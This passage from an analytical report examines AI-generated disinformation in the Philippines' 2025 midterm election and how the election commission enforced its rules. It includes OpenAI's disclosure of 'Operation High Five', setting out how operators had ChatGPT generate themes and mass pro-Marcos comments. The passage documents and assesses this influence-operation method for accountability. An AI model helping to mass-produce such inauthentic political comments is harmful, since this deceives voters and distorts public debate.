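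PressOne.PH's *Disinformation drove 2025 midterm election narratives, study finds* (28 October 2025) describes research by the Sigla Research Center, a Philippine group that studies political influence operations. According to the center, disinformation networks deliberately spread emotional and divisive stories to shape opinion and undermine trust in the election's outcome. One story presented Duterte as the victim of a kidnapping, and another presented the Marcos government as a puppet regime run by the president's wife and the Speaker of the House.

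The clearest use of AI was in a smear accusing Marcos of using drugs. Pro-Duterte influencers revived this old accusation, based on a viral clip known as the "polvoron video". They reinforced it with AI-generated clips, parody songs and memes, and it persisted despite fact-checks that disproved it, PressOne.PH reported. Sigla's researchers saw this as an example of how AI can strengthen an influence operation. Counting individual fakes would miss that cumulative effect.

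In *Chasing the Wind*, three Sigla researchers explain the group's method (Lanuza, Sanchez and Berizo, 2026). The team did fieldwork from October 2024 to March 2025, with case studies of Laoag City in the north and Cebu City in the centre of the country. They interviewed influencers, media workers and local leaders, ran group discussions, and followed the same stories online and offline. This approach, which they call "connective ethnography", can reveal arrangements that platform data would not show, such as the groups of vloggers in the Laoag area who manage campaign partnerships together.

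Lanuza and colleagues saw AI use grow during the election cycle. Before the campaign, politicians used it for cartoon-like greetings. During the campaign, operators used it for coordinated attacks on particular camps, and the national factions then used it on a larger scale. The researchers still described generative AI in online propaganda as "nascent", and they chose not to measure reach or count the votes an operation had changed.

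Sigla and the EU mission disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Sigla's fieldwork ended the month the EU monitoring began. Sigla also studied more than false posts. Its definition of influence operations includes satire and insinuation that may contain no explicit lie, so a campaign with few provable falsehoods could still contain many influence operations.

Some of the fieldwork supports the view that online deception had limited effects. In Laoag, a Marcos stronghold, residents dismissed the rifts within the Marcos family as a family quarrel, and the president's estranged sister Imee still came first there in the Senate race. In Cebu City, people offline discussed flooding, traffic and food prices, which had little to do with the most prominent political stories online.

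In the Influence Industry Project's *Influence Campaigns in the Philippines*, the journalist Regine Cabato argued that AI had sped up the production of disinformation, through both deepfakes and customised text. After Duterte's arrest, VERA Files found that more than 80% of the narratives it monitored favoured him. It traced false reports of mass resignations in the army and police to a handful of accounts whose formulaic scripts suggested AI use.

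Cabato also described many AI images on TikTok, including monuments to Duterte that don't exist and fake baby pictures of the family. Their makers presented them as entertainment and posted them all year, so they weren't covered by platform rules written for fake political endorsements. Fact-checkers would have trouble with them too, because a picture of an imaginary statue may flatter a politician without containing much of a factual claim about him. Her account of what the counts omit is convincing, but she gave no figures for how much of this material existed or how many voters saw it.

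### What surveys can add

Public opinion surveys could fill this gap by recording what AI-generated deception voters had seen and whether it had changed their minds, but those published around the election mostly covered other topics. IRI's national survey of April and May 2025 found that 66% of voters were confident in COMELEC's ability to organise the election and 57% considered defending the country's sovereignty against China an important election issue. IRI reported no result on exposure to AI-generated deception or its effects. Its concerns about information operations centred on China, and its assessment of the election also drew on meetings with more than 30 officials, candidates, journalists and others.

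*Filipino concern over online disinformation hits record high* (Chua, 2025) reports that a record 67% of Filipinos were worried about false and misleading information online in early 2025. Worry is a poor guide to exposure, since people may worry because they have seen many fakes or because politicians and journalists keep warning them. None of these sources measured whether AI deception changed any votes, so "limited impact" can only describe the campaign, not the election result.

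### AI-written comments: Operation High Five

Generative AI also produced political text, which is harder to recognise than a fake video. In June 2025 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts that used its models to write comments supporting Marcos. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) called the operation "High Five", after its five TikTok channels, many emojis and cheerful tone. The company's *Operation “High Five”* (2025) linked it to Comm&Sense Inc., a Philippine marketing firm. The firm had not replied to the Inquirer when the newspaper reported the accusation.

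The operators worked in three steps:

1. They gave ChatGPT social media posts about Philippine politics, especially about Marcos, and asked it to suggest themes for replies.
2. They had it write large batches of comments on each theme, usually of no more than ten words, in English or in Taglish, a mixture of Tagalog and English.
3. They used it to write sales pitches and statistical analyses of the operation, probably for a current client and for future ones.

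The comments praised the president or criticised Sara Duterte, sometimes using the nickname "Princess Fiona" for her. The Facebook accounts that posted them typically had no friends and were probably created in mid-December 2024. The five TikTok channels began posting in mid-February 2025, about when the Senate campaign opened. They all posted the same videos with different captions. Dozens of otherwise inactive accounts commented on the videos, perhaps to make the channels look popular.

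The operation posted at least thousands of comments. Most of those OpenAI found had no likes, replies or shares, and none had as many as ten. Under one ABS-CBN News post, several hundred of the roughly 23,000 comments were AI-generated. The TikTok channels each had between 6,000 and 12,000 followers, and their videos had from under 100 to more than a million views, but the fake activity makes those numbers unreliable. OpenAI placed the operation in the second-lowest of six impact categories, which is for campaigns that use several platforms but show little sign of reaching real people.

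OpenAI could identify the High Five operation because it could see the prompts. It would not have seen similar work done with another company's model, so High Five shows that this kind of campaign existed but not how common it was. Fact-checkers would probably not have caught it, since "good job, Mr President" is not a checkable claim. It is also an awkward case for COMELEC's resolution, because OpenAI's account mentions praise and insults but no false statements of fact.

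### A fake interview after the election

Senator Ronald dela Rosa, the best-known politician to share an AI fake in this period, did so after the vote. In mid-June 2025 dela Rosa, a Duterte ally who had just won re-election with the third-highest vote in the country, shared an AI-generated video of supposed student interviews about the vice president's impeachment. A young "student" in the video criticised the impeachment case, according to *‘Babification, tribute art’* (2026), an investigation of Facebook pages that use AI to promote the Dutertes. Sebastian Duterte, the mayor of Davao City, also shared the video.

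Dela Rosa was a partisan who would also vote on whether to convict the vice president in her upcoming Senate trial. But the election period had ended on 11 June, and COMELEC's prohibitions had lapsed with it. They probably would not have covered the video even a week earlier, because it concerned an impeachment, not an election.

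## How the rules were enforced, and what has followed since the election

### Registration

When the Senate campaign opened in February 2025, most of the candidates were missing from COMELEC's register. *Comelec eyes shutdown of unregistered socmed campaigners* (Aning, 2025) reported that the list of 7 February contained approved accounts for 29 of the 66 Senate candidates and 85 of the 155 party-list groups. The registration deadline had passed eight weeks earlier, and Garcia had said there would be no extensions. Ten of the 29 candidates were from Makabayan, which had objected to the registration rule in October, and two were from Lakas-CMD, the majority party in the House.

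Another four candidates and 12 party-list groups were "partially compliant". Some had sent paper documents that didn't match the electronic copies, or had filed them late or without a notary's signature. Others had named different social media managers for the same candidate or party. COMELEC told them to comply fully but set no deadline, which suggests it would still accept late papers.

COMELEC told those who had not complied to take down their campaign pages and said Task Force KKK would otherwise ask the platforms or the police to remove them. At least three Senate candidates who had trouble registering said nobody had officially warned them.

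There is no sign that COMELEC carried out the threat on any scale. Removing the pages of more than 30 Senate candidates would have been major news. The EU Election Observation Mission mentions neither such removals nor late registrations in its chapter on social media, which covers the last six weeks before the vote. It is therefore unclear whether the unregistered candidates eventually registered or COMELEC dropped the matter.

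The gaps made the register much less useful to voters, because a page missing from it might be a forgery or the real page of a candidate who had not registered it.

### Takedowns

COMELEC sent Meta, the owner of Facebook, 1,326 removal requests during the campaign, and Meta approved 94% of them within 24 hours, according to the EU mission. Garcia had told senators in 2024 that earlier requests could take months. COMELEC achieved this large improvement without any new power over the platforms.

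COMELEC relied on the platforms' goodwill. Meta, TikTok and Google had signed a "pledge of support" for its guidelines. COMELEC was also one of the first election authorities in the world to adopt voluntary guidelines on election integrity, according to Arizona State University's *Country Profile*. The International Foundation for Electoral Systems, which advises election authorities, had developed those guidelines with social media companies and election officials.

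TikTok removed 4,100 posts between 7 and 12 May, as well as three troll farms. The posts had violated TikTok's own policies, and the mission did not say how many COMELEC had reported. Some may have been ordinary campaigning, since TikTok had said it would not allow any political campaign posts.

Neither total shows how many posts involved AI. A request to Meta could concern a deepfake, a fake account or a false notice about a polling place, and the mission gave no breakdown. Without one, it is also impossible to tell whether the critics who feared censorship were right. The 94% approval rate might mean that COMELEC chose its targets carefully, or that Meta didn't review the posts closely before removing them.

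### Did COMELEC's work limit disinformation?

The EU mission attributed the limited impact of disinformation "in part" to COMELEC. The task force worked with 24 organisations, including government agencies, civil society groups and technology companies, so it could find more false posts than its own staff could alone. Posts usually disappeared quickly once COMELEC reported them. Lukasz Widla-Domaradzki, the mission's social media analyst, made the same argument to Chi in *Disinformation had ‘limited impact’ on polls*, saying that platforms generally removed disinformation within 24 hours.

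But the mission also named other causes. Meta had introduced an AI model to detect posts that broke its rules and was paying fact-checkers to review more material. TikTok had launched an "Election Hub" with basic facts about the vote and advice on spotting disinformation.

The mission's last explanation for the small number of disinformation messages, which contradicted media reports, was a limited understanding of what disinformation is. This is unclear, but the mission probably meant that journalists and politicians were using the word too loosely. That would explain why people expected more disinformation than the mission found, but not why there was so little of it.

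The mission would have needed a comparison to separate COMELEC's contribution from the others. It had no monitoring of its own from the 2019 midterms, the obvious comparison, because this was the EU's first full observation mission in the Philippines. It could have compared posts that COMELEC reported with similar posts that COMELEC did not report. The mission also did not say how many people saw the posts before Meta removed them, and a popular video can reach a large audience in a day.

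COMELEC could also report only what it or its partners had found. Widla-Domaradzki told Chi that coordinated inauthentic behaviour was "very hard to find", that the platforms had said the same, and that the full picture was beyond the mission's scope. Takedowns therefore probably worked best against single, obvious falsehoods, and much less well against networks like the one behind Operation High Five.

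COMELEC's own posts probably made little difference. Only six of the 276 posts the mission examined reached a larger audience, including the election day schedule and a precinct finder. The rest averaged about 400 reactions each, on a page with more than 1.5 million followers. The resolution required the task force to publish corrections of false claims about the election, but few voters would have seen them on that page.

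It is reasonable to believe COMELEC helped, since a false post that Meta removes can't spread further on Facebook, but the mission's evidence doesn't show how much. One of the other causes may be temporary. Meta had begun replacing its US fact-checking programme with user-written notes, and in March 2025 it said it planned to eventually do the same worldwide, according to Chi.

### France Castro's complaint

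The 24-hour figure is measured from when COMELEC sent its request, so a fake could be online for much longer. On 11 March 2025 Representative France Castro, a Makabayan candidate for the Senate, wrote to Garcia about AI-generated videos that linked her and her allies to communist rebels. An account posing as Makabayan's Facebook page had posted one of the videos on 6 March, and the video was still up, according to GMA News' *Castro asks Comelec, DICT to take down deepfake videos*. The account had existed since 27 December and had published at least three more posts the day before she wrote. Castro said complaints to the platforms had not been enough to get the false content removed.

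She asked COMELEC to do three things:

- have Meta remove the video and disable the account;
- have Meta act against similar accounts, for violating election law as well as Facebook's own rules;
- investigate the people behind the accounts, together with the police, the National Bureau of Investigation and the Department of Information and Communications Technology.

Castro's complaint fitted Article V of Resolution 11064 well, because it concerned deepfakes and a fake account, and the Senate campaign had begun a month earlier. But according to GMA News, she cited Resolution 11116, the anti-discrimination guidelines COMELEC had issued in February. These treat red-tagging as an election offence, whether or not anyone used AI. This was probably the better rule for her to cite, because she didn't have to prove how the video was made.

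Garcia replied that COMELEC was "very much willing to assist". GMA News reported no takedown or investigation, and the outcome remains unclear. The EU mission, which began monitoring on 28 March, found red-tagging online despite COMELEC's warnings and resolutions.

### The case against Harold Respicio

In its best-known prosecution, the task force pursued Jeryll Harold Respicio, a lawyer and accountant running for vice mayor of Reina Mercedes, a town in Isabela province. He had posted Facebook videos in which he claimed to show how someone could hack the counting machines and change the results. The case did not involve deepfakes. The task force filed a complaint with Manila prosecutors on 28 February 2025, the Inquirer reported in *Isabela vice mayoral bet faces rap over poll manipulation videos*.

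Garcia called the claims very dangerous because they conditioned the public to think someone could rig the result. He said the task force would also seek to have Respicio disqualified and disbarred and his accountant's licence revoked, according to GMA News' *Comelec files cybercrime complaint vs Isabela vice mayoral bet*.

Respicio argued that someone could alter a precinct's results if the machine there was connected to the internet before printing them. Garcia answered that the machines print the results first and transmit them afterwards, so everyone would already know the count in each precinct. This is a good answer as long as poll workers keep the machines offline until the results are printed, and Respicio wanted the rules to require this explicitly.

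Namfrel, the poll-watching organisation, thought the rules already made this clear enough, but still recommended an explicit instruction "to dispel any doubt", according to ABS-CBN's *Isabela bet responds to cyber libel rap over election hacking claims*. Respicio later said that COMELEC had released an updated version containing the instruction, and he apologised for any mistake in his reading of the rules. He had a point about the wording, but his videos went well beyond it, and in one he claimed that backdoor programs could override the machines.

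The complaint against Respicio cited the Cybercrime Prevention Act and Article 154 of the Revised Penal Code, which covers unlawful publication, according to the Inquirer's *Comelec sues local bet who claimed ACMs hackable*. ABS-CBN and the EU mission called it cyber libel, although a footnote in the mission's report gives Article 154. The reported charge was not based on Section 261(z)(11), the basis COMELEC had named in the resolution, even though that section fits an alarming claim about the vote count much better than it fits most deepfakes.

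Respicio won his election. COMELEC suspended his proclamation as the winner but lifted the suspension on 2 June. On 17 June he surrendered to a Manila court, which had issued a warrant for his arrest on two counts, one for each of two videos. Bail was 64,000 pesos, according to Amor (2025) in *Isabela vice mayor-elect surrenders to Manila court over cybercrime charges*. He still insisted that what he had said was true.

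No verdict appears to have followed. Respicio was still vice mayor in October 2026, when the interior secretary ordered an investigation into his outburst at a town council session (Tupas, 2026, *Vice mayor probed for outburst during session*).

The EU mission described his case as "particularly concerning" and cited it as an example of COMELEC's tendency to answer concerns about the election "either dismissively, or punitively". The criticism is fair. Garcia could rebut the technical claim in a few sentences, and a criminal complaint and threats to two professional licences did not make the rebuttal more convincing. The case also supports Danilo Arao's 2024 warning that officials would use the fight against fake news to target their critics, although COMELEC relied on ordinary criminal law, not Resolution 11064.

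### No known penalty for a deepfake or a missing label

Garcia promised that the task force would respond in the same way to falsehoods about candidates, party-list groups and voters. But there is no known show-cause order, prosecution or disqualification over a deepfake or a missing AI label. The EU mission mentions none, and neither do the fact-checkers at Tsek.ph and FactRakers or the journalists who covered the task force. COMELEC could still have sent a show-cause order without announcing it.

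COMELEC used these powers against other conduct. It issued show-cause orders over vote buying and sexist remarks, and it disqualified one candidate for such remarks. After the election, it told the EU mission that it had handled around 1,000 cases that might lead to disqualification, mostly over vote buying and misuse of state resources.

Deepfakes are harder to punish than a candidate's sexist joke at a rally, because the joke has witnesses and the maker of a deepfake can hide behind an anonymous page. Getting Meta to remove the video is much quicker than finding out who made it. If the fake was about a candidate and not about the vote, COMELEC would also have had to defend its doubtful reading of Section 261(z)(11) in court.

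None of this explains why nobody seems to have been penalized over labels. Ang Probinsyano had reposted AI-generated videos on its own Facebook page without the spoken notices, so COMELEC would have known where to send an order. Perhaps COMELEC didn't notice the posts, or thought the written disclaimers were enough.

### The elections of 2026

COMELEC's *Resolution No. 11064* (2024) still applied to one election after the midterms, the first parliamentary vote in the Bangsamoro region. The authorities moved that vote from May to October 2025, and then to 14 September 2026. Murcia reported that COMELEC told candidates and parties there to register their online accounts with Task Force KKK between 22 June and 24 July 2026. Registration closed about seven weeks before the vote, compared with five months before the midterms, so fewer of the pages that campaigns opened late were probably left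 off the register.

The resolution's rules on AI also covered this election, although Murcia's report dealt only with registration. Voting went ahead on the new date. One serious problem that day involved paper ballots, not AI. Officials in a town in Basilan province found pre-marked ballots in 36 precincts, and thousands of voters had to wait for replacements, according to Mantaring (2026) in *Pre-shaded ballots found in 36 voting precincts in Basilan town*.

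The village and youth council elections due on 2 November 2026 fell outside the resolution, so COMELEC would have needed new AI rules for them. They did not take place because President Marcos signed Republic Act 12326 on 24 September, which moved them to 13 November 2028, and COMELEC cancelled its preparations. VERA Files' *FACT CHECK* (2026) reported that opponents had filed two petitions against the law by mid-October. Damicog's *Comelec warns public against fake news on 2026 BSKE* (2026) reported that the Supreme Court had not suspended the law by 25 October.

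The postponement also led to false claims. A Facebook reel posted on 7 October claimed that the Supreme Court had rejected the postponement, and another user shared a screenshot with the court's logo and an image of its verified page. Later that month, a Facebook post announced that candidates would start filing their papers on 26 October, and COMELEC responded with an advisory that there would be no such election that year. Neither VERA Files nor Damicog mentioned any use of AI, and such posts can be made without it. Section 261(z)(11) most clearly covers false reports about whether an election will take place, and it remains in force whether or not COMELEC renews its AI rules.

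### Garcia's hope for a law before 2028

In December 2026 Garcia hoped for a new law against fake accounts and paid influencers before the 2028 presidential election. He also wanted candidates' social media spending to be regulated, according to Radyo Pilipinas' *COMELEC, umaasa na magkaroon ng bagong batas Vs Pekeng accounts* (2026). He admitted that social media was harder to monitor because people could create many fake accounts for a campaign. The state broadcaster's short report did not mention AI or deepfakes.

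Garcia had been worried about influencers' fees since October 2024, and COMELEC had dropped the register that was supposed to expose them. A law would give disclosure a firmer legal basis, since Chief Justice Gesmundo had written in the tarpaulin case that Congress could regulate private citizens' campaign displays if it did not regulate their content. Under that standard, a duty to disclose payments would be easier to defend than a ban on false posts.

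Such a law would still depend on the country's campaign finance rules, which are weak. Spending limits have not changed since 1991, and several candidates told the EU mission that the limits prevented them from reporting their expenses truthfully. Candidates who already understate their spending have a reason to omit payments to influencers too. The Supreme Court also ruled in 2009 that people become candidates only when the campaign period begins, so the limits don't apply to anything they pay influencers before then. The new law would achieve little unless Congress dealt with both problems.

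Congress has a poor record on election law. The EU mission reported that attempts to replace the 1985 election code have repeatedly failed for lack of political will. The latest, introduced in 2022, was still under review in mid-2025. Members would also be regulating their own campaigns, including any influencers they hire.
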